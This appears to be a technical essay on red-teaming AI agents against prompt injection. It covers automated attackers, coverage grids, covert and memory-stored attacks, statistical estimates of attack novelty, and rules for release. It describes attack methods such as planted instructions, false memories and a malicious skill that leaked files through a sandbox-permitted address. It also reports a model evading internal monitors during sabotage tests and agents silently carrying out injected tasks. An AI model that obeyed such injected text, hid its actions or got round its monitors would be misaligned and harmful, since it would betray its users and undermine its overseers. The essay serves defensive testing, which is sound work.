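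GPT-Red's attacks also depend on the target. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which means the attacker had learned to exploit differences between the models.

Developers still use transferred attacks because retraining an attacker takes time and money. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *AutoPI* that training Climbing the Hill, a small attacker, would take at least 78 hours of GPU time on their equipment. Climbing the Hill's developers had used paid commercial models as targets, which would add to the cost, and they reuse the finished attacker because retraining it for every new target is expensive. A cheaper compromise is to replay old attacks on every test version of a model and optimise new ones only against the version the company plans to release.

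### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker better at what already works, so the attacker can stop trying other strategies. Suppose an attacker starts by using two strategies equally often, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies each strategy's share of attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The better strategy's share would rise from 50% to 75% after one round and to 99.6% after five. In the next 1,000 attempts, the attacker would use the other strategy only about four times and would probably fail each time, so the developer would be unlikely to learn that it works.

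Real automated attackers also rely heavily on a few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis examined successful attacks by three automated systems on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1% of the scenarios, but over 99% of its successful attacks claimed authority and 95% appealed to an obligation. The three most common techniques of another system, PIMiner, appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks.

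*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system whose results Damianakis and Psounis cite, tested two ways of searching for attacks. A search that only refined successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5%, compared with 40.0% for one that only tried new attacks. But the first search found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the second found 81. A company that judged its attackers by success rate would therefore choose the search that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

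Repetitive attacks can also make poor training material. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, most of them based on two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic had a similar problem with early versions of Opus 5.5. Training them to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

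### Ways to widen the search

The most direct remedy is to reward an attacker for being different as well as successful. Beutel and colleagues (2024) used a numerical measure of how much an attack's style differed from that of earlier attacks. But attackers learn to exploit the measure. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), they were rewarded for variety when they changed capital letters or added irrelevant words, which made the text look different without changing how the attack worked. Google therefore rewards the attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new methods of manipulation rather than new wording. A person or another model must then judge whether a method is really new.

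Another remedy is to keep a varied archive of attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method developed for jailbreaks, uses a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and looks for a successful attack for every square. With ten kinds of harm and ten styles, the grid has 100 squares. An attacker with only one working style could fill at most ten of them, and the empty squares would show where to search next.

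AutoPI uses a similar idea for prompt injection. It lists 132 ways of constructing an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes an attack of every kind. When an attack fails, the same model diagnoses why and revises it. With 529 attempts per scenario, this full search broke 42.9% of the scenarios and used 31 techniques. When AutoPI instead spent the same number of attempts revising one strong existing attack, it broke 67.0% of the scenarios but used only 20 techniques.

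Damianakis and Psounis created both AutoPI and the list, so AutoPI has an advantage when they use the list to measure variety. When they compared the attacks with a measure that doesn't use the list, PIMiner did as well as AutoPI or better across all scenarios. A more basic limitation is that a list or grid can only direct the search towards kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of. Such a search can produce new attacks of those kinds, but finding a new kind still requires a more open search.

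Restricting an attacker to one technique can reveal weaknesses that an unrestricted search misses. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's general attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to text disguised as part of the conversation's structure, it succeeded in 64%. The general attacker could have used this technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

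Varying the defenders also helps. GPT-Red's developers at first trained it against a single model, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they added defenders with different strengths, no single strategy worked on all of them, so GPT-Red had to look for each one's weakness.

Developers can change the attacking model too. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Weaker attackers can also find techniques that stronger ones miss. Six techniques appeared only in AutoPI's successful attacks and three only in those of competing systems, even though Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search. Since GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, it may share some blind spots with the OpenAI models it tests, so developers have reason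 to also use attackers built on other companies' models.

Finally, a developer can give the attacker information that outsiders don't have. If an attack raises the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test that reports only success or failure will probably show no change. An attacker that sees the probabilities can detect the improvement and keep refining the attack. GPT-Red often receives such probabilities, and the Atlas attacker reads the agent's private reasoning. Criminals have neither, but they may still be able to copy an attack that somebody else found or discover it by trial and error. Internal access is therefore a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting success rate is a poor estimate of how often outsiders would succeed.

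### Cost, variety and realism

| Method | Cost | Variety | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red team | Skilled work for each new model or product | Can invent whole situations, but depends on a few people's ideas | High when the team attacks the finished product |
| Competition or live bounty | Prizes, plus the cost of running models and judging | Many people's ideas, but prizes encourage reuse of what works | Human attackers, but fixed scenarios and often no product safeguards |
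| Attacks transferred from older models | Low after the first search | Mostly weaknesses that older models had | Similar to a criminal reusing known attacks |
| Attacker trained on current models | From dozens of processor hours to a full-scale training run | Narrow unless the training rewards or forces variety | Often knows more than a criminal and gets many more tries |
| Search through a list of techniques | About 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt for AutoPI | Broad, but only within the list | Knows the user's request and gets hundreds of tries |

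The number of runs a search needs depends heavily on the target model. AutoPI's full search needed about 750 runs of the agent for each scenario it broke on Qwen3.6-35B, and about 7,400 on Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku figure makes the search look more efficient than it was, because the standard attack it starts from could break four of the six scenarios by itself, and the other 44,000 or so runs added only two.

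Cheap automated attacks are best for checking every version of a model, since they catch old weaknesses that return. Experts' time is better spent on the finished product and on situations the automated tests leave out. Each method can also provide ideas for the other. For example, Rehberger needed to invent the obstacle-filled website only once, and a developer could now have a program generate thousands of variations on it.

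As models become more resistant, both kinds of search will return mostly failures. Two successes in 44,000 runs could mean that Haiku 5.5 has few weaknesses left, or that it has many of a kind that AutoPI doesn't look for. Damianakis and Psounis varied only how the injected text was written, not where or when the agent would encounter it.

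## Measuring how much of the range of attacks has been tested

AutoPI's 44,000 runs against Haiku 5.5 covered many wordings of an attack but only six scenarios. Testers can find gaps like this with a coverage grid, which records the combinations they have tried. Each axis is one way attacks can differ, such as wording or scenario, and each cell combines one value from every axis. An empty cell is a kind of attack the testers haven't tried.

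### A grid with seven axes

The small grid below is for an office assistant.

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Entry channel | Email, web page, shared document |
| Form | Text, image, file metadata (such as a file's name) |
| Goal | Steal data, delete files, make a payment |
| Timing | Immediate, or stored in memory for a later task |
| Concealment | The agent's answer reveals the harmful action or hides it |
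| Number of agents | One, or two working together |
| Attacker knowledge | The product only, or the user's request as well |

Three axes have three values and four have two, so the grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 cells. At 200 attempts per cell, testers would need 86,400 attempts for a single model. If they distinguished six entry channels instead of three, the number of cells would double to 864.

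Software engineers often deal with this problem by pairwise testing. They choose tests so that every pair of values from different axes occurs together at least once, instead of trying every combination. For this grid, nine tests are enough.

| Test | Channel | Form | Goal | Timing | Action | Agents | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Text | Steal data | Immediate | Hidden | One | Product |
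| 2 | Email | Image | Delete files | Immediate | Revealed | Two | Product and request |
| 3 | Email | Metadata | Payment | Stored | Hidden | One | Product and request |
| 4 | Web page | Text | Delete files | Stored | Revealed | One | Product and request |
| 5 | Web page | Image | Payment | Immediate | Hidden | Two | Product |
| 6 | Web page | Metadata | Steal data | Stored | Revealed | Two | Product |
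| 7 | Document | Text | Payment | Stored | Revealed | Two | Product and request |
| 8 | Document | Image | Steal data | Stored | Revealed | One | Product and request |
| 9 | Document | Metadata | Delete files | Immediate | Hidden | One | Product |

The grid has 123 possible pairs, such as an image with stored timing, which test 8 covers. Each test covers 21 pairs, so a few tests can cover many of them. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because channel and form alone make nine pairs and each test covers only one of them.

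Pairwise testing can miss attacks that depend on three values together. Only test 2 uses an image in an email, and its attack is immediate, so no test covers an emailed image that plants a false memory. Covering every set of three values would take at least 27 tests. Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because many bugs result from a combination of just two settings, but prompt injections may depend on more. Testers should therefore add tests for the cells where a successful attack would do the most harm. They also need many attempts in each cell, because a few failed attacks would leave a wide confidence interval for the success rate.

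A test can include every combination of its chosen tasks and attacks and still be narrow. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 banking tasks, nine harmful goals and four types of attack, and ran all 576 combinations on nine open models. The attacks hijacked the models in 82% to 100% of cases. This is strong evidence about banking tasks completed in one session, but the test didn't cover other kinds of work or attacks stored in memory.

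Research as a whole has gaps too. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of the agent they concerned and how long the attack took to unfold. Seven cells contained no defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, so another reader might place some papers differently.

### INFUSE and its missing runs

Some recent studies have tested many more combinations. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 long tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, and included 56 attack scenarios. It planted the attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Across 19 models, it recorded 41,824 runs with attacks, 26,220 of them without a defence. On average, 19.6% of the attacks on undefended agents succeeded according to a model that judged the runs, and 15.4% according to automatic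 checks for evidence such as a stolen file.

Even a study of this size leaves many combinations of task and attack untested. Its 40 tasks and 56 attacks give 2,240 combinations per model, or 42,560 for all 19 models, and the undefended runs could cover at most 62% of them. Some combinations are impossible because the task offers no suitable place for the attack. But the number of runs also varied widely between models, from 94 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 1,977 for Gemma 3 12B.

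Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the injected text. Those runs belong in the grid as incomplete tests rather than failed attacks.

GPT-5, by contrast, completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, but the attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time. It often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the task and carried it out with the rest. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually have seen nothing wrong.

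### Attacks the user would not notice

In most scenarios, the Gray Swan competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent's answer hid it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, investigated why some successes stay hidden and others don't. They tested four models on 949 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo, and divided the attack success rate into two parts:

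attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is covert if the agent's final answer doesn't reveal it, and overt if it does. For example, a user might ask how much they spent in March, and a transaction record might contain an instruction to change their password. If the agent changes the password and reports only the March total, the attack is covert.

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks to see what the agent did next. In 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. In 71% of the overt cases, it stopped working and wrote its answer. They attribute the difference to the agents' final answers, which tend to describe whatever the agent did last.

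An attacker can exploit this by steering the agent back to its original task. Lee and colleagues designed an attack to do this, and its covert success rate was 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the best existing attack, depending on the model. Testing with only ordinary attacks would therefore underestimate how often a determined attacker could stay hidden. However, the researchers considered only the final answer, and a user might still notice the change when the old password stopped working.

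### Attacks stored in memory

Concealment matters more when an attack enters the agent's memory, because a user who doesn't notice the attack can't delete it before it takes effect. In April 2026, Chu found that benchmarks for attacks that continue across sessions were missing, but several research groups have now built them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested an attacker who sends one email and never sees how the agent responds. The attack succeeds if the agent stores a false memory without telling the user and that memory changes what the agent does in a later session. They trained a model to write these emails by having it practise on a simulated personal assistant they had built. The emails succeeded in 49 of 56 new cases against the assistant OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code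 toolkit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results weaken the objection that laboratory attackers succeed only because they know too much. This attacker knew roughly how such assistants work, but not which model the victim used, what its memory contained or what the user would ask.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent has stored a false rule. In one example, the agent reads a note telling it to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The testers then remove the note, start a new session and ask for an ordinary summary. Across 288 cases of this kind and four combinations of agent and model, agents that had stored a rule from outside material followed it 59% to 76% of the time. On average, in 56% of these later sessions, the agent followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no sign of trouble.

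The rates that Wang and colleagues report exclude cases in which the agent never stored the rule. The first session's task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely. These rates therefore can't be compared with the results for a single unexpected email.

Even "stored in memory" may be too broad to be a single value on the timing axis. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive topic, so a tester who followed it with an ordinary request would see no effect. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that the success and duration of such attacks vary substantially with the system, the model, the attacker's goal and the sequence of sessions. The form of the attack may also matter. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) covers false rules planted through text, images and PDFs, and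 their effects on four kinds of later work (email, calendars, shared documents and forms). These two axes alone give 12 combinations.

### Routes the grid left out

Zhang and colleagues' work was one of four findings about AI agents published within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes another, in which the company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome run one of nine preset tasks, such as reading Gmail. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted outside access to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but the gap was still open eight versions later. By default, the user still has to approve the task, but if they have turned approvals off, the agent reads the data silently.

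The other two findings concerned the model and its connectors, which link an agent to services such as Slack. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues needed fewer than ten malicious training examples to make a model write insecure code, according to *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), an account of all four findings in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that connectors often gain new abilities after a company has approved them.

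A tester could have filled all 432 cells of the office assistant's grid and still missed the faked click and the poisoned training examples, because neither depends on text that the agent reads while working. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes another attack missing from the grid, one closer to ordinary prompt injection. The attacker plants false data instead of instructions, such as a false label showing where a message came from, and the agent handles the message as it normally would one from that source. A detector that looks for commands would miss this attack because it contains none. Adding an axis to separate instructions from false data would double the number of cells again.

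The number of agents has also proved to be a useful axis. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports on experiments by the security company Zenity with OpenAI's Atlas browser. When Zenity's researchers tried to have Atlas complete a purchase on Amazon, OpenAI's safeguards stopped it, so a test of Atlas alone would have recorded a blocked attack. But when they had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, to do it, Rufus completed the purchase without any manipulation.

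Zenity also found entry channels a tester could easily overlook. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a malicious calendar invitation took over a computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Every AI browser Zenity tested was also vulnerable to a website that filled the browsing history with false visits, which the agent could later read as facts about the user.

### Withholding whole families of attacks

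Testers can't include an attack that nobody has imagined in a grid, but they can measure how well a defence works against attacks that are new to it. To do this, they sort known attacks into families, such as forged approvals or fake error messages. They train the model or probe on some families and test it on the others. The invented results below show why it matters whether a family was used in training.

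| Families | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven used in training | 20% | 1% |
| Three withheld | 20% | 12% |

Training removed 95% of the successful attacks in the familiar families but only 40% in the withheld ones. The 12% success rate in the withheld families is a much better estimate for a new kind of attack than the 1% rate in the familiar ones. Training can even make attacks from an unseen family more successful, as in the experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe.

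Testers should withhold whole families of attacks from training, not just individual attacks. If they divided the 63 near-copies from the Gray Swan competition at random between training and testing, the model would be trained on almost the same attacks it was later tested on. Testers should also repeat the test with different families withheld, because some families resemble the training attacks more than others.

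Repeating the training is affordable for a small detector but expensive for a large model. Developers also have good reason to train the released version on every attack they know. If they do, the 12% measures their training method, not the released version. They could permanently keep one family out of training, but users would then have less protection against a known attack. The withheld family would also stop being a fair test once engineers started adjusting the product in response to the results.

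### The Good–Turing estimate

Withheld families show how well a defence handles something new, but not how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose testers collect 400 successful attacks on an agent, sort them by strategy, and find 12 strategies that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is

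share of further successes that use a new strategy ≈ 12/400 = 3%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 400 attacks at random and treat it as the last to arrive. Its strategy would be new only if it were one of the 12 that appear once, and the chance of that is 12 in 400. If the next successful attack comes from the same source as these, the chance that its strategy is new should be about the same.

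The 3% is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, 100,000 attempts would produce 500 successes, about 15 of which would use a new strategy. The estimate doesn't show how many strategies remain undiscovered or how much harm they could do.

The estimate also depends on how the testers sort the attacks. If they divided strategies more finely, so that 60 appeared only once, the estimate would rise to 15%. Near-copies lower the estimate. If 63 of the 400 successes were near-copies of one template, counting them as a single attack would leave 338 successes and raise the estimate to about 4%.

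The most important assumption is that future attackers will resemble past ones and attack the same product, which stops being true when the product gains new tools. During May and June 2026, PromptArmor tracked a new ChatGPT feature that lets connectors write instructions directly into the model's context. The number of connectors doing this rose from zero to 283 in under two months. No attack collected in April could have used that feature, so an estimate made then would not have accounted for it, no matter how many attacks the tester had collected.

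The assumption also fails when attackers have new motives. Competition participants pursue goals chosen by the organisers to win prizes. A criminal may prefer many small payments, and a political group might want to change what agents tell voters without stealing anything. Defences also change what attackers do. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes reporting a series of flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in software projects. He learned from each fix where the protection now ended, and so where to look next.

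The estimate is therefore most useful for deciding how to continue a search. If 15% of further successful attacks would be new, more searching of the same kind is likely to find new ones. If the figure is 3%, testers would probably learn more by trying another entry channel or bringing in different attackers.

### What a coverage report should contain

A coverage report should show the grid, including any axes and values that the testers considered but left out. For each cell, it should give the number of scenarios, attempts and successes, and state whether the attacker was a person or a program, what it could see, and how many tries it had. The report should distinguish cells that are impossible, untested or incomplete from those in which every attack failed. Otherwise a developer could lower the average attack success rate by leaving out difficult cells.

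The report should also include the results for withheld families, with an explanation of how the testers defined a family, and the Good–Turing estimate, with the list of strategies used to calculate it. Finally, it should identify the exact product: the model, its standing instructions, its tools and safeguards, and the harness, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results.

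Publishing a complete grid would also help attackers by showing them where the product is weakest. A developer could publish the axes and the number of tests in each cell, and give each cell's success rate only to outside evaluators and large customers.

### When to test again

INFUSE shows that test results can go out of date when the harness changes. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI with the same models. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Chance may explain part of the drop. The result also doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer, since nobody adapted the attacks to them.

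Standing instructions can matter just as much. On tasks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because agents were especially vulnerable, explicit warnings about injected text cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A developer who later shortened those warnings to save money could undo much of the improvement without changing the model.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Every pair of values in the grid, since resistance can improve on one surface and worsen on another |
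| New harness, approval rules or standing instructions | Every pair of values, with attacks adapted to the new version |
| New tool, or a read-only tool that can now make changes | That tool with every harmful goal and every other tool that brings in outside text |
| New or changed memory | Attacks planted in one session and triggered in later ones |
| Fix for a reported attack | The original attack, variations on it, and other routes to the same goal |
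| Newly published kind of attack | A new value or axis, starting with the most harmful goals |

The row for fixes needs particular care. Meged told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole he had reported, but that by the final round he could still recover secrets through a channel that none of them had closed. Repeating only the original attack would have made every patch look successful.

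Connectors change too often for developers to run a full test after every update. PromptArmor, which sells software for monitoring connectors, found that 931 of 2,517 changed over about six weeks and that existing connectors gained 1,686 tools. One change every nine minutes would amount to 160 a day, though any one company uses only a small share of these connectors. Many changes are minor, such as a reworded description, and an automated run of known attacks may be enough to test them. But 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. When a connector changes like this, the developer can use ordinary software to keep the new tools switched off until testers have tried them.

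## How much remaining risk is acceptable at release

Keeping a connector's new tools switched off until testers have tried them removes some risk, but the agent may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody tested. An attack success rate alone is not enough to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's published rates measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

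### From a success rate to a number of victims

A developer can estimate the expected harm per day by multiplying four numbers:

tasks per day × share of tasks that meet an attack × attack success rate × average harm per success

Take an invented example in which a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, 1 task in 100,000 encounters an attack, and 0.2% of those attacks succeed. The agents would face 100 attacks a day, and attackers would hijack one agent every five days on average. If each hijacking costs the victim €500, the expected loss is €100 a day.

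Now suppose that attackers decide agents are worth attacking, and 1 task in 1,000 meets an attack. The agents then face 10,000 attacks a day, of which 20 succeed. The expected loss rises to €10,000 a day, or about €3.7 million a year. The agent has not changed, and repeating the test would still give 0.2%. A success rate that was acceptable at release can therefore become unacceptable later, only because attacks have become more frequent.

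Heavier use has the same effect. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "dots", agents that are always on. An agent that works all day will usually read far more outside text than one its user calls twice a day.

The share of tasks in which an agent encounters an attack is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Google counted suspicious pages in a web archive, but that count doesn't show how often agents open them. A developer can count the attacks its own detectors flag, but this leaves out the attacks they miss, which matter most.

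A developer can also work backwards from the number of hijackings it is willing to accept. To keep to one a month, it would need an attack success rate below about 0.03% if agents met 100 attacks a day, and below about 0.0003% if they met 10,000. Supporting the first figure would take about 9,000 independent trials without a successful attack, and supporting the second would take about 900,000. When attacks are common, a developer will rarely be able to show by testing alone that an agent is safe enough, and will have to limit the harm that each successful attack can do.

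### How averages understate targeted attacks

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the four numbers are unrelated to each other. A more careful estimate adds up the harm for each type of task and user:

expected harm per day = Σ Nᵢ × qᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of tasks of type i, qᵢ is the share of those tasks exposed to an attack, sᵢ is the attack success rate and hᵢ is the harm per successful attack. Attackers have strong reason to send more attacks where both the success rate and the possible gain are high, which would make these numbers correlated.

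In another invented example, 1 user in 1,000 is a finance clerk whose agent could lose €200,000, while every other user's agent could lose €50. The average possible loss is about €250. Attacks succeed 2.8% of the time on one of 14 equally common types of task and never on the others, so the average success rate is 0.2%. An attack that reaches a random user during a random task causes an expected loss of €0.50. An attack on a finance clerk during the vulnerable type of task causes an expected loss of €5,600, or 11,200 times as much. If one attack in a hundred were targeted this way, these attacks would account for 99% of the expected harm.

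The same average success rate can also carry very different risks of sudden, widespread harm. A 0.2% rate might mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who identifies the one that works could put it on a popular page and hijack thousands of agents in a day. Developers would have to repeat each attack many times in testing to tell the two cases apart.

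### Four rules for release

People who agree on how to calculate the risk can still disagree about when to release an agent. Some would refuse to release any agent that combines dangerous permissions, following Willison's advice or Meta's Rule of Two. A major advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. An agent that can't send anything out can't leak a document, however many attacks it faces. Customers can also apply the rule without testing the agent, since they only need to know which permissions it has.

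But it is hard to be sure that an agent lacks a permission. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran in a sandbox that limited which internet addresses it could contact. VentureBeat reports that, days after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that looked like a "skill", a document that teaches the agent a procedure. The instructions made Claude send the user's confidential files out through Anthropic's own service address, which the sandbox permitted. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5. And if careful companies don't offer an agent with the forbidden combination of permissions, users may assemble one from separate tools or buy one from a less careful company.

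A second rule sets a maximum attack success rate for each surface. VentureBeat advises corporate buyers to run their own injection test, set a pass threshold, and reject any agent that exceeds the allowed rate. A limit set before testing is harder to relax as launch approaches. Developers already make written commitments on other risks. OpenAI, for example, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't give a similar threshold alongside Astra's injection results, so readers can't tell what success rate would have delayed the release.

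The trouble with a numerical limit is that the result depends so heavily on the test. Different tests gave these results for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 0.0% |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9.0% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
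| Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports them as robustness scores of 1.000 and 0.910. Under a limit of 1%, Sol would pass the first test and fail the other four. A limit therefore means little unless somebody also specifies the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and keeps replacing the attacks as developers train against them. A developer that chooses all of these can pass by choosing an easy test.

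OpenAI follows a third rule with its Atlas browser, which is to make the risk as low as practicable, tell users about the rest, and keep improving the product. Besides running its rapid response loop, OpenAI tells users how to protect themselves, for example by keeping the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need. This rule suits a problem that the NCSC expects to persist, because a developer who waited for a complete solution might never release anything. Live use also shows developers which attacks criminals attempt.

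However, a developer following this rule decides for itself what is practicable, while its users bear many of the losses. British workplace safety law uses a similar standard, but courts can judge the employer's decision. Employers must also keep reducing a risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, but there is no agreed upper limit for the risk from agents.

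Monitoring may also miss harmful actions. With Astra, OpenAI began checking all outside use involving tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its user's wishes. But Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and an attacker could inject an instruction to carry out sabotage too.

The fourth rule matches the agent's permitted actions to its measured robustness and requires confirmation for irreversible actions. Under this rule, an agent that attackers hijack once in 100 attempts could still summarise news, but a person would have to approve its payments. TechRepublic recommends mandatory human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. The rule keeps low-risk uses available and limits the harm from each successful attack. Testers can establish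 that limit more reliably than they can establish a very small attack success rate.

Confirmation protects users only if the agent asks for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company puts the confirmation policy in the model's instructions and trains the model to follow it. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for important messages and 0.94 for other confirmations. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions.

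OpenAI later tested its models with and without this policy in realistic workplace software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but could always be completed safely.

| Share of tests with a harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
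| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a lot, particularly with transactions. It helped Astra much less, and made no clear difference to how often Astra sent out private data. These tests measured the models' own mistakes, not injection attacks, so a model deceived by an injection might skip asking for confirmation more often. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore ask for confirmation whenever the agent attempts a listed action.

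Users must also understand what they are approving. Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, doesn't think it is fair to tell Cowork users who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A confirmation that shows the recipient, the amount and the attached files gives users something to check, unlike a general warning about suspicious behaviour.

### What the four large developers publish

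Customers need test results to apply any of these rules, and developers publish very different amounts. This table describes results published with particular models because each company's practice has changed between releases.

| Developer and model | Surface | Attacker | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Coding, computer use and browsing separately, plus a Gray Swan benchmark | Automated attacker or red-teamers, with 10 to 200 attempts per scenario | Rates with and without safeguards on three surfaces |
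| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors only | Known attacks | One score for the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | One average for indirect attacks, plus a Gray Swan average over coding, tools and computer use | GPT-Red, plus Gray Swan's collected attacks with up to 15 attempts | Gray Swan result with safeguards on |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No injection rates | – | General claims of improvement |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo tasks | The benchmark's own attacks | Rates with and without added safeguards |

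The rows for Google and Meta rely on comparisons that VentureBeat made in the first half of 2026. LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of safeguard tools, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result covers only how well the detectors handled one public set of attacks, so it doesn't show how a finished Meta product would perform on a particular surface.

OpenAI's single score for GPT-5.5 was 0.963, which means about 3.7% of known attacks through connectors succeeded. The previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 0.998. This small drop in score means the share of successful attacks rose from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 27. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the analysis inadequate and argued that a realistic test couldn't produce a score as high as GPT-5.4's.

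Less than three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card listed GPT-5.5's connector score as 1.000. OpenAI explains that comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those published at launch. The company may therefore have fixed the weakness, but someone who read only the later card wouldn't know that the launch version had scored lower. By contrast, when Anthropic tested GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a 20.8% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

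By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing much more informative results. It dropped the connector test and the newer test of search and function calls because recent models had saturated both. In tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or by about two thirds. The different number of attempts explains only a little of the gap between these reductions. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, which prepared it better for the first test than for the second.

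OpenAI doesn't report Astra's rates for coding, computer use and other tools separately in the card's text, so a company that plans to use Astra only for coding can't tell whether 8.5% overstates or understates its risk. The 8.5% also can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Anthropic used the earlier set of 1,130 attacks, on which Sol scored 20.0%, compared with 27.0% on the later set.

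Outside tests now fill some of the gaps for Google and Meta. Gray Swan's public tracker includes Gemini 4, and Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's own results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic tested Meta's Muse Spark, a newer model than the Llama series, and found that attackers had a 16.5% chance of breaking it within 15 attempts, the lowest rate in that comparison for any model not made by Anthropic. Anthropic still reports Gray Swan results for its newer models, and calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on that benchmark.

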